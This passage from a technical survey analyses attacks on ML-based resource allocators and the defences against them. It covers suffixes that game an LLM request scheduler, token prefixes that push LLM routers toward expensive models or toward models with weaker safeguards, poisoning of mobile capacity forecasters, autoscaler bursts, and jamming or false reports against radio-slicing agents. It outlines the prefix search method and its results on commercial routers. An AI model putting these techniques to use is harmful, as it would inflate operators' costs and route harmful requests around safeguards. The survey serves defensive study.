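| Prediction lowered, original text kept | 1.10 | 1.01–1.19 |
| Suffix added and prediction lowered, every answer 512 tokens long | 1.05 | 0.92–1.18 |

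In the second row, where the scheduler ignored predictions completely, the suffix still made requests 1.22 times faster. Lowering the prediction without changing the text made them 1.10 times faster. Jumping the queue therefore seems to speed requests up by between 5% and 17% in this setup (1.43 ÷ 1.22 is about 1.17), though the intervals are wide enough to make even that range uncertain. The benefit might be larger on a busier server with a long queue, since with 25 requests and 16 slots most requests barely have to wait.

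Ordinary requests did not become slower on average, but in the main test with 16 slots, 43% of them finished later than they would have without the attack. The 95th percentile of the slowdown was 1.45, but each workload had only 20 ordinary requests, so this figure mostly reflects the one or two that were slowed the most.

TRAIL repeats its estimates, which should correct some of the deception. Dai and colleagues gave the probe partly written answers and compared its predictions for altered and unaltered requests. The gap shrank from 95 tokens before the answer began to 20 tokens once 256 tokens had been written. By then, though, the altered request has already started early, and the limit on pauses may keep the scheduler from interrupting it.

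### Making the estimate less precise

Dai and colleagues tested two simple defences. A floor raises every prediction below a minimum to that minimum. Grouping rounds every prediction up to the next multiple of a fixed interval. Both apply to all users, so the operator doesn't have to identify who is cheating. The table gives the results with 16 slots. Each defence has its own baseline because Dai and colleagues tested them separately.

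| Rule | Speed-up of altered requests | Slowdown of ordinary requests, 95th percentile | Ordinary requests delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1.43 | 1.35 | 37% |
| Floor of 80 tokens | 1.36 | 1.26 | 27% |
| Floor of 120 tokens | 1.20 | 1.22 | 59% |
| No grouping | 1.42 | 1.43 | 55% |
| Intervals of 32 tokens | 1.42 | 1.38 | 51% |
| Intervals of 64 tokens | 1.35 | 1.21 | 40% |
| Intervals of 128 tokens | 1.25 | 1.13 | 44% |

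The widest intervals work because they create ties. The average prediction for an unaltered request was about 105 tokens, and a successful suffix brought it below 20. Rounded up to a multiple of 128, both become 128, and the suffix gives no advantage. The remaining speed-up of 1.25 is close to the 1.22 that altered requests got when the queue ran in order of arrival, so wide intervals may have removed nearly all of the unfair priority and left only the effect of shorter answers.

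The floor of 120 tokens reduced the cheats' advantage by a similar amount, but the share of ordinary requests that were delayed rose from 37% to 59%. Much of that rise could be due to chance, because the share was 37%, 43% and 55% in three batches of the same test with no defence.

Ties also remove information that makes shortest-first scheduling useful. With 16 slots and no attack, ordinary requests still finished 2% to 3% faster with a floor than without, but the probe ranked honest requests poorly to begin with, so the ties removed little useful information. A scheduler with an accurate probe would lose more, and these tests don't measure how much.

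### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive model

Many applications have access to several models at very different prices. A router reads each query and computes a score S for how much the query needs the expensive model. It then compares the score with a threshold τ:

- if S < τ, the cheap model answers;
- otherwise, the expensive model answers.

The operator sets the threshold τ using a sample of typical queries, so that a chosen share of them, often half in research tests, goes to the expensive model. To cheat this router, a user makes a query look as if it needs the expensive model, whereas cheating TRAIL meant making a request look quick to process.

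When a user tricks the router into choosing an expensive model, the application's owner usually pays for it. Suppose an application charges 2 cents per query, and the cheap model costs 0.5 cents per query and the expensive one 3 cents. If the queries split evenly between the models, the average cost is 1.75 cents and the owner earns 0.25 cents per query. A user who always gets the expensive model costs the owner a net 1 cent per query, which cancels the profit on four average queries. A competitor could also do this to run up the owner's bill.

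Honest queries can also send too much traffic to the expensive model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) set the routing threshold using a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, aiming to send half of all queries to the expensive model. With that threshold, about 98% of multiple-choice exam questions and school mathematics problems went there, so each kind of question needed its own threshold. An operator whose customers suddenly change what they ask would see costs rise as sharply as under an attack.

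### Prefixes that reach the expensive model

Shafran and colleagues attacked four open-source routers by adding a short prefix of tokens to the query. Their program starts with one token repeated. It then picks a random position, tries 32 random replacements there, and keeps whichever version the router scores highest, repeating these steps up to 100 times. It needs the router's scores but not its gradients. One prefix works for any query, so the attacker needs to run the search only once. The search took about 6 to 31 minutes on a single graphics processor.

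When the attacker knew the router, 73% to 100% of the queries that would have gone to the cheap model went to the expensive one, depending on the router and the type of question. No query moved from the expensive model to the cheap one. The answers didn't get worse as they did with JIL. On mathematics problems, where the expensive model was clearly better, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%.

The two attacks probably differ because their estimators use different inputs. TRAIL's probe uses the internal state of the model that writes the answer, so a suffix that distorts the estimate can easily distort the answer too. A router is a separate, much smaller system, and a large model can often answer normally despite a string of nonsense that has misled the router. This makes router attacks more attractive to someone who wants to use the answers.

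Attackers who don't know the target router can build a prefix on a different router and hope that it transfers. In one set of tests, Shafran and colleagues built a separate prefix for each query and tried every pairing of the four routers on three types of question. In 31 of the 36 combinations, more than half of the queries originally sent to the cheap model moved to the expensive one. The lowest share in any combination was 11%.

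They also tried the reusable prefixes on commercial services in late 2024, with mixed results:

- Unify, set to send about half of the queries to GPT-4o, sent it another 79% to 91% of the remainder. The total cost rose 1.7 times.
- NotDiamond already sent 82% of unaltered queries to GPT-4o, and the prefixes moved only 15% to 21% of the rest.
- OpenRouter sent nearly everything to a cheaper Llama model. Nine of the 40 prefixes moved every query to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the other 31 had no effect.

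These services and the models behind them have probably changed since then, so the figures are better evidence that such attacks can work on a hidden router than of how vulnerable any service is today.

Prefixes can also push a query towards the cheap model. A user would rarely want this, but someone who intercepts other people's queries might. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) diverted 94.8% of the affected mathematics problems this way on the most vulnerable router, and the whole system's score fell from 38 to 15. Such prefixes can also send a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. On that router, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%.

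### Filtering altered queries

Because the prefixes look like gibberish, a filter can detect them by their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Even a small model can compute it. For one router, Shafran and colleagues found a threshold that caught 97% of altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of unaltered ones. When they changed the search to also favour natural-looking text, the filter caught none of the new queries at the same threshold. The change made the attack less effective in some cases. For example, its success against that router on mathematics problems fell from 98% to 70%.

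The other filters they discuss have practical drawbacks. A capable language model could judge whether each query looks natural, or rewrite it to remove odd strings, but the extra call uses up the savings that justify having a router. The operator could instead watch for users whose queries reach the expensive model unusually often and raise the threshold for them. This requires some history for each user, which an attacker can avoid building by opening new accounts. The higher threshold would also affect legitimate users who often ask hard questions.

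Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard, a small trained detector that sits in front of the router. They had noticed that one of the routers represents simple queries with a prefix much like legitimate complex queries, so the detector has to learn a finer distinction. It pairs each new query with four known legitimate ones, decides whether the two queries in each pair belong to the same category, and takes a majority vote. A decision takes 0.009 seconds.

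RerouteGuard classified 99% to 100% of queries correctly on four sets of questions and three kinds of attack. One of the attacks uses readable prefixes, which a language model writes based on what hard questions have in common. The perplexity filter caught none of these prefixes. A majority vote among the four routers didn't help either, because the same prefixes misled most of them.

Comparing queries in pairs was important to avoid flagging honest users. A simpler version of the detector, which judged each query alone, did well on open-ended questions like those in its training data but flagged more than 85% of honest multiple-choice and mathematics questions.

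RerouteGuard is weaker against an attacker who prepares for it. When the attacker could use the gradients of both the router and the detector, 26% to 32% of the attacks succeeded, but none succeeded when the attacker could use only the detector's score. All of these tests used attack methods that Zhang and colleagues already knew about, and the training data included examples of each, so a new method could succeed more often.

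False alarms may be the larger problem in daily use. Zhang and colleagues give the average rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. The detector was right on 96% of 11,421 honest but complex questions, so it would have blocked about 4% of them. Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries, 100 of them altered, and half of the honest ones are complex. Even if the detector caught every altered query and never flagged a simple honest one, it would still block about 2,000 honest queries, or 20 for each attack it stopped. Sending flagged queries to the cheap model is less severe than rejecting them, but most of the honest queries among them need the expensive model.

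## Injected load that misleads forecasts and autoscalers

Traffic can mislead an allocator without any disguise or false claim if the allocator uses real traffic to predict future demand. The sender often gains no capacity and aims only to make the operator provide too much or too little.

### Forecasting capacity instead of traffic

An operator has to reserve capacity for a network slice before the traffic arrives. If it reserves exactly the amount given by a traffic forecast trained to be as close as possible, it will reserve too little about half the time, and every shortage can break an SLA. *DeepCog* (Bega, Gramaglia and colleagues, 2019) therefore trains a neural network that uses the past 30 minutes of traffic to forecast how much capacity to reserve for the next five.

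What makes the forecast different is the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. In its simplest form, any shortage costs a fixed amount α and any surplus costs its own size. The operator sets α to the number of surplus units that it considers as bad as one broken SLA. The training method needs a slope everywhere, so the working formula includes a small constant ε. If x is the reserved capacity minus the actual demand, the loss is

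- α − εx, if x ≤ 0 (a shortage or an exact match);
- α − x/ε, if 0 < x ≤ αε (a very small surplus);
- x − αε, if x > αε (a larger surplus).

The table gives some values for α = 1, ε = 0.1 and an actual demand of 0.50, on a scale where 1 is peak traffic.

| Capacity reserved | x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.10 | 1.01 |
| 0.49 | −0.01 | 1.001 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
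| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Falling short by 0.01 incurs ten times the penalty of reserving 0.20 too much. The penalty is barely larger for a large shortage than for a tiny one, so training mainly reduces how often shortages happen. With these settings, reserving 0.10 more than the demand gives the lowest penalty.

On traffic from a mobile network in a large metropolitan area, DeepCog cut the operator's costs by at least half compared with reserving whatever a traffic forecaster predicted. Adding a fixed margin of 5% of peak traffic to the forecast still left costs 140% to 400% higher than DeepCog's. DeepCog saves money by adjusting the spare capacity to the expected demand, so someone who can shift the forecast can use up the spare capacity.

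### Adding and withdrawing load

Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, studied how an outsider could do this. They work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. Many earlier attacks on forecasters let the attacker rewrite the whole input, which nobody can do to a live network. Their attack respects three constraints:

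- Input windows overlap. The forecaster reads the six latest measurements, so each one affects six forecasts in a row. An attacker who acts repeatedly has to work with the effects of their own earlier changes.
- The past is fixed. The attacker can change only the current measurement.
- The future is unknown. Whether it does more harm to raise or lower the forecast depends on the demand that comes next, and the attacker can only estimate that.

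In each interval, the attacker estimates the next interval's traffic with their own forecaster. They then query the operator's model for its predictions with the current load unchanged, with a fixed amount added, and with the same amount removed. They compare each prediction with their estimate and choose the change that gives the highest loss, or do nothing if neither change would raise the loss.

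Suppose the attacker expects a demand of 0.50 and the model would reserve 0.60, for a loss of 0. Adding load would raise the reservation to 0.68 and the loss to 0.08. Withdrawing load would lower the reservation to 0.48 and raise the loss to just over 1, so the attacker withdraws load.

Miermont and colleagues argue that an attacker could obtain the necessary measurements with an ordinary software-defined radio. Base stations send unencrypted control messages that assign radio resources to phones, and a listener can add up the assigned resources to estimate a cell's traffic. An attacker who can't query the operator's model could train a substitute on the same measurements, though the substitute might be a poor copy.

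To add load, an attacker only needs connected devices that send more data. Reducing load is harder because the attacker can't stop other people's traffic, but they can keep their own devices transmitting continuously and then disconnect some of them. This requires measurement intervals of several minutes, so that the attacker has time to estimate the current load and respond before the interval ends.

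The attack takes more devices and traffic than it first appears, because the devices must transmit constantly. They must already be sending 10% of peak traffic before the attacker can withdraw that much, and there must be enough of them to send 20% if the attacker also wants the option of adding 10% when that would do more harm. Miermont and colleagues altered recorded traffic rather than using real devices, so their results don't account for these requirements.

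### How much the forecasts suffered

The first set of recordings covers internet traffic in central Milan in late 2013. Miermont and colleagues used 25 areas, measured every ten minutes, with three weeks of data for training and three for testing. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) released the second set, five weeks of hourly measurements, in 2024. The researchers used one cell at each of 30 base stations from this set. They trained a separate model for each area or cell, based on DeepCog's design and the loss settings in the table above.

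Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's forecasts by adding random errors to the true future traffic. A "good" forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.025, in line with published models, and a "poor" one had four times that. The errors averaged zero, which real forecasting errors may not, so the researchers regard the results as an upper limit for each level of accuracy.

The next table shows what happened when the attacker forecast well and each change was worth 10% of peak traffic.

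| | Milan, before → after | ITU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.13 → 0.23 |
| Intervals with a shortage | 2.9% → 10.5% | 2.3% → 4.4% |

Each shortage adds about 1 to the loss, which is not a percentage error, so the additional shortages in Milan account for roughly 0.08 of the 0.18 increase. The rest must come from larger surpluses and from forecasts that ended up only just above the demand, where the loss formula is also steep.

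The attack shifted forecasts by similar amounts, by 21% on average in Milan and 17% in the ITU data. It caused more additional shortages in Milan because many forecasts there were already only slightly above demand. The ITU models tended to reserve more capacity than necessary, which left more room for error. An operator that keeps little spare capacity will therefore save money on ordinary days but be easier to push into a shortage.

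The attack did less damage when the attacker's forecasts were poor, but still more than randomly choosing whether to add or withdraw load. With perfect knowledge of the future, which no real attacker has, the loss in Milan reached 3.1 times its normal level. The size of the change mattered more than the quality of the attacker's forecasts. The damage was greatest in the next forecast and faded as the altered measurements left the six-measurement window.

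Because accurate forecasts help the attacker, Miermont and colleagues suggest that operators restrict access to traffic measurements or add noise to any they publish. This would hinder attackers who rely on the operator's data, but it would do little against those who get the measurements by listening to the radio channel.

### When the model trains on altered traffic

Operators retrain forecasters because demand changes, so altered measurements can end up in the training data. Miermont and colleagues trained models only on altered Milan traffic and tested them on two and a half weeks of clean traffic. The table shows how much higher these models' average loss was than that of models trained on clean traffic.

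| Size of change (share of peak) | Random direction | Poor forecasts | Good forecasts | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.00 |
| 10% | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| 20% | +0.25 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The random changes did the least harm to an already trained model but the most harm as training data. One explanation Miermont and colleagues offer is that well-aimed changes follow a regular pattern, which the model can learn without losing the real one, while random changes only obscure the traffic.

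An attacker who wants lasting damage might therefore do better with random bursts, which require neither forecasts nor access to the model. However, these models were trained only on altered traffic. The effect would probably be much smaller if an operator retrained on several months of data and an attacker had altered one week of it.

### Training a forecaster to resist

Adversarial training includes altered examples so the model learns to perform well despite them. Denoising, another defence, tries to restore the original measurements before they reach the forecaster. Ilbert and Zhang (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, compared the two using hourly call volumes from 100 base stations in Milan.

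Their forecaster predicts each hour from the values one, two, and 24 hours before it. They trained a second forecaster entirely on altered sequences. Their third system puts a detector and a denoiser in front of the ordinary forecaster. If the detector flags a sequence as altered, the denoiser tries to repair it.

The table shows each system's mean squared error. The attacker could change a value by up to 30% of the range of traffic in the training data.

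| System | No attack | One value altered, in 20% of sequences | All three values altered, in 50% of sequences | All three values altered, in every sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecaster | 0.0173 | 0.0212 | 0.0662 | 0.1145 |
| Adversarial training | 0.0509 | 0.0513 | 0.0544 | 0.0579 |
| Detector and denoiser | 0.0188 | 0.0251 | 0.0507 | 0.0760 |

After adversarial training, attacks barely changed the forecaster's error, but its error on clean traffic nearly tripled. If the attacker alters all three values, linear interpolation between these results suggests that the ordinary forecaster has a lower average error than the adversarially trained one when fewer than about 37% of sequences are attacked.

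The detector and denoiser raised the error on clean traffic by only 9%, even though the detector classified just 61% of clean sequences correctly and sent the other 39% for unnecessary repairs. Those repairs evidently did little harm to the forecast. Under the lightest attack in the table, though, the ordinary forecaster still did better than either defence.

These tests assume an attacker who knows everything about the forecaster and can rewrite values from the previous day. Ilbert and Zhang intend this as a stress test. An attacker who can only add or withdraw load now could not make most of these changes, so both defences might help less in practice. The penalty for adversarial training might also be smaller if the operator trains against weaker changes. In Miermont and colleagues' retraining test, well-aimed changes of 10% raised the loss on clean traffic by 0.01 to 0.06. They did not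 test whether the retrained models resisted the attack better.

Mean squared error also weights shortages and surpluses equally. A defence that lowers this error could still leave the operator with more shortages, which the DeepCog loss penalises most.

### Paying for servers after the load has gone

Anyone can send requests to a public website, so misleading an autoscaler takes less equipment than misleading a base station. The Kubernetes formula described earlier reacts to load, while Google's forecasting service predicts it. *RobustScaler* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2022) describes the tradeoff between starting servers early, which may leave them idle, and starting them late, which keeps users waiting.

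Hybrid autoscalers combine forecasts with reactions to live measurements, often by choosing one decision when the two disagree. *OptScaler* (Zou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead gives both kinds of information to an optimiser. A forecast supplies the expected load, and live measurements keep correcting the estimate of how much processor time that load requires. The optimiser then chooses the number of machines, allowing for the time it takes to add them and for random noise, which differs from bursts that someone has timed to do harm. In tests, this reduced violations of service targets by more than 36% compared with common reactive, predictive and hybrid methods, and the payment platform Alipay now uses it.

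Servers usually stay on for a while after a burst, so a short attack can waste capacity for longer than it lasts. In the earlier Kubernetes example, high load made the controller grow a group from ten copies to fifteen. If an attacker caused that load and stopped after one minute, the five extra copies would sit idle for about five minutes, because Kubernetes waits that long before it shrinks a group.

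One minute of attack makes the victim pay for about 30 minutes of server time (five copies for six minutes). If the attacker repeats the burst every six minutes, sending traffic only a sixth of the time, the victim pays for fifteen copies almost all the time. Users may suffer too, because a short burst can end before the new copies have started.

Security researchers have called this alternation of bursts and silence the Yo-Yo attack since the 2010s. Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes*, that the autoscaler can prolong the effect of a short attack.

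Removing idle servers sooner would lower the bill, but the group would then be small again when the next burst arrived or when ordinary traffic resumed after a short lull. Forecasting may not solve the problem either. A forecaster that relies on daily patterns might ignore irregular bursts, but if the attacker sends them at the same hour every day, it might learn to start servers in advance. The attacker could then skip some days, and the operator would still pay for the extra servers.

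### Stopping growth when requests look malicious

An operator could limit scaling when the extra load appears malicious. *SPARK* (Jiang, 2026) presents a Kubernetes autoscaler that does this. It is meant to stop both attacks that take a site down and "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which aim to run up the victim's bill.

SPARK has three layers. A filter at the edge of the network drops floods of packets, and a second layer limits how many requests each source can send. A controller then combines current load and a load forecast with a legitimacy score:

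legitimacy score = successful responses ÷ all responses

If the score falls below 0.85, the controller caps the number of copies, whatever the forecast.

In the test, 80% of requests were legitimate and 20% were malformed requests that the server answered with an error. An ordinary reactive autoscaler grew to 15 copies, while SPARK stopped at 8. The filter dropped 92% of the malicious traffic.

It isn't clear how much the score contributed to this result. If the filter had removed 92% of the malicious requests before the server answered them, about 98% of the remaining responses would have been successful, and the cap would not have applied. Jiang also gives no figure for how well the 8 copies served legitimate users.

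More importantly, the malformed requests could be identified by the errors they produced. An attacker could instead send valid searches or page requests that take a lot of processor time. The server's successful responses would raise the legitimacy score, so SPARK's result is little evidence of how well it would handle this kind of load. The limit on requests per source might still help, unless the attacker spread the requests over many sources.

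The score can also cap growth when the site needs more capacity. An attacker could trigger the cap during a real rush by sending enough malformed requests to push errors above 15% of responses. Overload might also trigger it without an attacker, because overloaded servers produce errors. In another of Jiang's tests, legitimate traffic rose from zero to 500 requests per second within 30 seconds, and 18.7% of requests timed out with reactive scaling and 12.6% with predictive scaling. If the score counted timeouts as errors, it would have been about 0.81 in the reactive case, low enough to stop growth.

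Chan and colleagues measured the harm such a cap can do. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognise addresses scanning a website for pages such as "admin" and "login". Their system diverts traffic from those addresses to an isolated group of servers. If attacks make up more than a chosen share of recent traffic, it also lowers the maximum number of copies for everyone else from five to one.

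The experiment used 200,000 requests, about 12% of them attacks. With the threshold at 10%, the cap took effect, and the system returned an average of 1,434 server errors. At 20%, the cap never took effect, and the average fell to 489. The system diverted attacking addresses in both cases, so the cap did more harm than good here.

Diverting individual sources affects honest users less than limiting the whole site, but it depends on recognising the attackers. Chan and colleagues' classifier learned from requests that failed because a page was missing or forbidden. An attacker who sent very frequent requests from many addresses, all for the home page, would not produce those failures.

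## Jamming and false reports in mobile radio networks

An attacker can also mislead an allocator without adding load, by interfering with other users' transmissions or falsifying the network's measurements. Mobile networks are exposed to both because anyone nearby with a transmitter can reach the radio channel, and newer designs let several companies run parts of the same network.

### What a slicing agent decides

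A base station has a fixed number of resource blocks in each short time slot. Operators commonly divide them among three slices. The broadband slice carries video and downloads and needs many blocks. The urgent slice carries traffic such as commands to factory robots, which needs fewer blocks but very low delay. The sensor slice serves large numbers of simple devices that each send little data. (The technical names are eMBB, URLLC and mMTC.)

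In Open RAN (O-RAN), outside companies can write the xApps that make this division. The xApps run on a "near-real-time" controller, which receives measurements from the parts of the base station over a link called E2 (Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*). The control loop takes only 10 milliseconds to 1 second, so no person could review the xApps' decisions before they take effect.

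In reinforcement learning, the state is the information an agent reads before deciding, and the action is the decision it makes. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) simulates an agent that chooses which slices to serve in each slot. *Jamming-Resilient PRB Reservation for Latency-Critical O-RAN Network Slicing* (Delavari and Farooq, 2026) simulates one that acts every 10 milliseconds and can add blocks from a reserve pool to each slice's minimum quota.

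| | Tashman and Cherkaoui | Delavari and Farooq |
|---|---|---|
| State | Free blocks, which slices have requests, and each slice's priority | 15 figures, including demand, backlog, delay and the share of blocks that are usable |
| Action | Serve or skip each slice | Add or remove reserve blocks for the broadband and urgent slices |
| Reward | Total priority of the slices served successfully, minus 2 for each slice in breach of its SLA | Penalties for slow broadband, for delayed urgent traffic and for using the reserve |

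### How failed transmissions change the policy

An attacker jams a transmission by sending interference on its frequencies so that the receiver can't decode it. Jamming a whole cell takes a lot of power, but a selective jammer disrupts only a few transmissions, chosen for their effect.

When a transmission fails, the phone sends back a short negative acknowledgement (NACK), and the agent gets no reward for serving that request. Many agents keep an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward for each action in each state. After every decision, they update it:

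new Q = Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − Q)

Here α sets how quickly the estimate changes, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0, and Q for serving the urgent slice starts at 1. Each jammed attempt multiplies Q by 0.9, so after ten attempts it is about 0.35. If serving another slice has a higher Q, such as 0.5, the agent then rarely tries the urgent slice and gets little evidence that the jamming has stopped.

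Avoiding jammed blocks is sensible while the jamming lasts. It becomes misallocation if the agent keeps avoiding them afterwards.

### The original attack

Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, introduced this attack in a simulation with 30 phones and 11 resource blocks. The jammer was itself a reinforcement-learning agent. It listened to find out which blocks were free, chose some to jam, and counted the resulting NACKs as its reward. It didn't need to decode the NACKs, because it could recognize them by their short length and timing.

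The attack lasted 10,000 slots of 0.23 milliseconds each, or 2.3 seconds. Shi and colleagues compared the learned jammer with one that always chose the largest immediate effect ("greedy" in the table) and one that chose at random. Each could jam up to five blocks at once. The agent's average reward before the attack was 3.03.

| Jammer | Recovery time (slots) | Largest drop in average reward | Total loss of reward during recovery |
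|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2,038 | 2.71 | 1,410 |
| Greedy | 1,365 | 1.77 | 889 |
| Random | 1,202 | 2.27 | 1,141 |

The recovery times probably overstate how long the policy stayed wrong. Shi and colleagues counted the agent as recovered once its average reward over the past 1,000 slots was back to normal. Even if the agent recovered instantly, this average would take about 1,000 slots to return to normal, because it would still include failures from the attack.

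The total losses also suggest that the jamming did most of its harm while it was happening. If the agent had recovered instantly from the learned jammer, the drop in the average would have shrunk steadily from 2.71 to zero over 1,000 slots, for a total of about 1,357. The measured total was 1,410. The difference is less than the agent normally earns in 20 slots, or 5 milliseconds. This estimate assumes that the reward was steady towards the end of the attack.

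Continued learning also helped the agent against the greedy jammer, which was predictable. The agent's reward rose during that attack as it learned to work around the jamming. One defence that Shi and colleagues propose stops the agent from learning whenever its average reward falls by 10%. This shortened recovery when the learned jammer could jam three or more blocks, but it also prevents the agent from learning to avoid a predictable jammer. A real change in demand could also lower the reward by 10%, and the agent would then stop learning when it needed to adapt.

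Shi and colleagues also tried hiding or faking NACKs to confuse the jammer, but a jammer may not need them. In *Robust Network Slicing*, Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2023) simulated a jammer that alternates between listening and jamming near several base stations. It considerably reduced transmission rates without direct feedback on whether its jamming had worked.

### Broken SLAs and recovery

Shi and colleagues measured the agent's reward, which doesn't show whether each slice got the service its customer had paid for. Tashman and Cherkaoui therefore studied a similar attack with an SLA for each slice, also on a simulated base station with 11 blocks.

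| Slice | Blocks needed | Chance of a request in each slot | Priority | Share of requests it must serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 5 | 60% | 0.6 | 85% |
| Urgent | 3 | 40% | 0.4 | 95% |
| Sensors | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 80% |

A slice meets its SLA if, over the past 20 slots, it has served the required share of requests and averaged at least 80% of the nominal data rate. If all three slices have requests and the agent serves them within their SLAs, the reward is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.3. If jamming blocks the urgent and sensor slices long enough to breach both SLAs, the penalty of 4 far outweighs the 0.6 still earned, and the reward falls to 0.6 − 4 = −3.4.

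The attacker can jam slices that need at most five blocks in total. They don't know the slices' priorities or the base station's policy, so they train their own agent by watching the radio channel and counting NACKs. The base station's policy stays fixed during this training, which makes the attacker's task easier than it would be against an agent that keeps adapting.

With this budget, the attacker can block either the broadband slice, which uses all five blocks, or both the urgent and sensor slices, which need only four. The attacker's agent is rewarded for each failed transmission, so it learned to target the two smaller slices.

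The urgent slice is also the easiest to push into breach. It makes eight requests in 20 slots on average, so one failure lowers its service rate to 87.5%, below the required 95%, and that failure counts for up to 20 slots. The broadband slice averages twelve requests and can lose one without a breach, since it still serves 92%. The sensor slice averages six and can also lose one without a breach.

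Without jamming, Tashman and Cherkaoui found almost no SLA violations. Under attack, the urgent and sensor slices had high and nearly identical violation rates, while the broadband slice was hardly affected. The paper shows these rates only in a chart, without exact figures.

In the recovery test, violation rates rose in all three slices during the attack. Once the jamming stopped, the broadband slice's rate quickly fell to zero, and the other two took longer. The agent's reward eventually returned to the level of an agent that had never faced an attack. Tashman and Cherkaoui describe the recovery period only as "nonnegligible". They attribute the slower recovery of the two smaller slices partly to stricter SLA thresholds, but the sensor slice has the loosest threshold of the three. Their other explanation, that the attacker concentrated on those two slices, fits better.

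These results don't show how much the agent's policy contributed. The three slices need nine blocks in total, and the base station has eleven, so the agent can always serve all three. If its policy shifted, it skipped slices it had room for. It could do this because a jammed slice earns nothing whether or not the agent serves it. But failed transmissions alone would also break the SLAs, and the 20-slot window would prolong the breach even if the policy never changed. Attacking a second agent with a frozen policy would separate these effects.

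### Showing the agent that blocks are unusable

An agent can mistake jamming for a bad decision if nothing in its state distinguishes them. The state in Tashman and Cherkaoui's model contains no sign of jamming. Delavari and Farooq's agent receives the share of blocks that are currently usable, so it can respond directly to a loss of capacity. Their simulator provides this figure, but a real base station would have to estimate it.

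Delavari and Farooq also describe an after-effect that doesn't depend on learning. Suppose 90 packets arrive every 10 milliseconds and the base station can send 100. If jamming cuts its capacity to 60 for one second, 3,000 packets pile up. Afterwards, the backlog shrinks by only 10 packets every 10 milliseconds, so urgent traffic is late for another three seconds. Phones at the edge of the cell make this worse because they need more blocks for the same amount of data.

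The agent therefore uses its reserve blocks both before and during an attack, so the queue is short when jamming begins. In simulation, urgent traffic exceeded its delay limit much less often than with methods that only react to jamming. The simulated jammer varied in strength but switched on and off at regular intervals of 1.25 seconds, and an irregular jammer might be harder to prepare for.

Reading more measurements also gives an attacker more to falsify. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) simulates an attack on an xApp that assigns resource blocks to connected vehicles. A jammer or a compromised device fakes its signal strength, so the agent bases its decisions on false data. Users' data rates fell by up to 40%. The simulated attacker had full access to the model, which an insider is more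 likely to have than an outsider with a transmitter.

### A cell that exaggerates its quality

False reports can also come from the network's own equipment. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple xApp that assigns one block for every X megabits per second of throughput. If a phone's measured throughput is lower than the xApp expects, the phone gets one more block for every X megabits per second of shortfall. With X = 2, a report of 14 megabits per second instead of the expected 20 would bring three extra blocks, whether or not the report was true. A false report can also take resources away, since the controller may reduce a high-priority service's share if a report understates how many blocks the service uses.

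Traffic steering, which decides which cell serves each phone, also relies on such reports. A quality predictor uses the cells' reports to estimate what service a phone would get from each cell, and the steering xApp moves phones to cells with better predictions. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), Aizikovich and colleagues study a network where different operators run different cells and can't fully trust each other. In their attack, APATE, one cell misstates its performance figures, the predictor overrates it, and the steering xApp sends it more phones.

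The attacking cell served an average of 10.61 phones, compared with 4.27 when it sent accurate reports. Aizikovich and colleagues call this a 248.5% greater allocation, but the increase is 148.5%, because 10.61 is 2.485 times 4.27. The phones and radio signals in their experiment were simulated, but the false reports passed through real open-source controller software that an operator could run.

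Unlike a jammer, the attacking cell benefits directly. For example, it may earn money for serving more phones. The neighbouring cells lose those phones, and the phones may get worse service if the attacking cell can't provide the service that was predicted.

### Detecting the false reports

Aizikovich and colleagues also built a learned detector, MARRS, which classifies each cell's reports as trusted or untrusted. On simulated attacks, it classified 99.2% of reports correctly. It caught every false report, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct, which gives an F1 score of 0.978.

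These figures imply that roughly 18% of the test reports were false and that the detector flagged about 1% of the honest ones. False reports would probably be much rarer on a real network, and most alarms would then be wrong, as with RerouteGuard. If 10 of every 10,000 reports were false, the detector would flag about 100 honest reports and at most 10 false ones.

Aizikovich and colleagues set the detector's threshold to give the highest F1 score, so the detector may do less well on new data. They also didn't test an attacker who knew about MARRS and adapted to it. Such an attacker could exaggerate less, or increase the exaggeration gradually, gaining fewer extra phones but lowering the risk of detection.

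*KPI Poisoning* suggests why small exaggerations might work. Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues added random changes to emulated reports and trained a neural network to find them. Detection rates ranged from 62% to 99%, and were higher when the changes were larger and when the detector saw a longer series of reports. Random changes aren't designed to avoid detection, and some false measurements are provably undetectable from the data alone.

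Another check would compare the predicted service with what phones receive after they move. This would need measurements from the phones or from another source that the attacking cell doesn't control.

### Whether authentication would help

The two attacks require different kinds of access, so authentication has a different effect on each.

| | Selective jamming | False reports from a cell |
|---|---|---|
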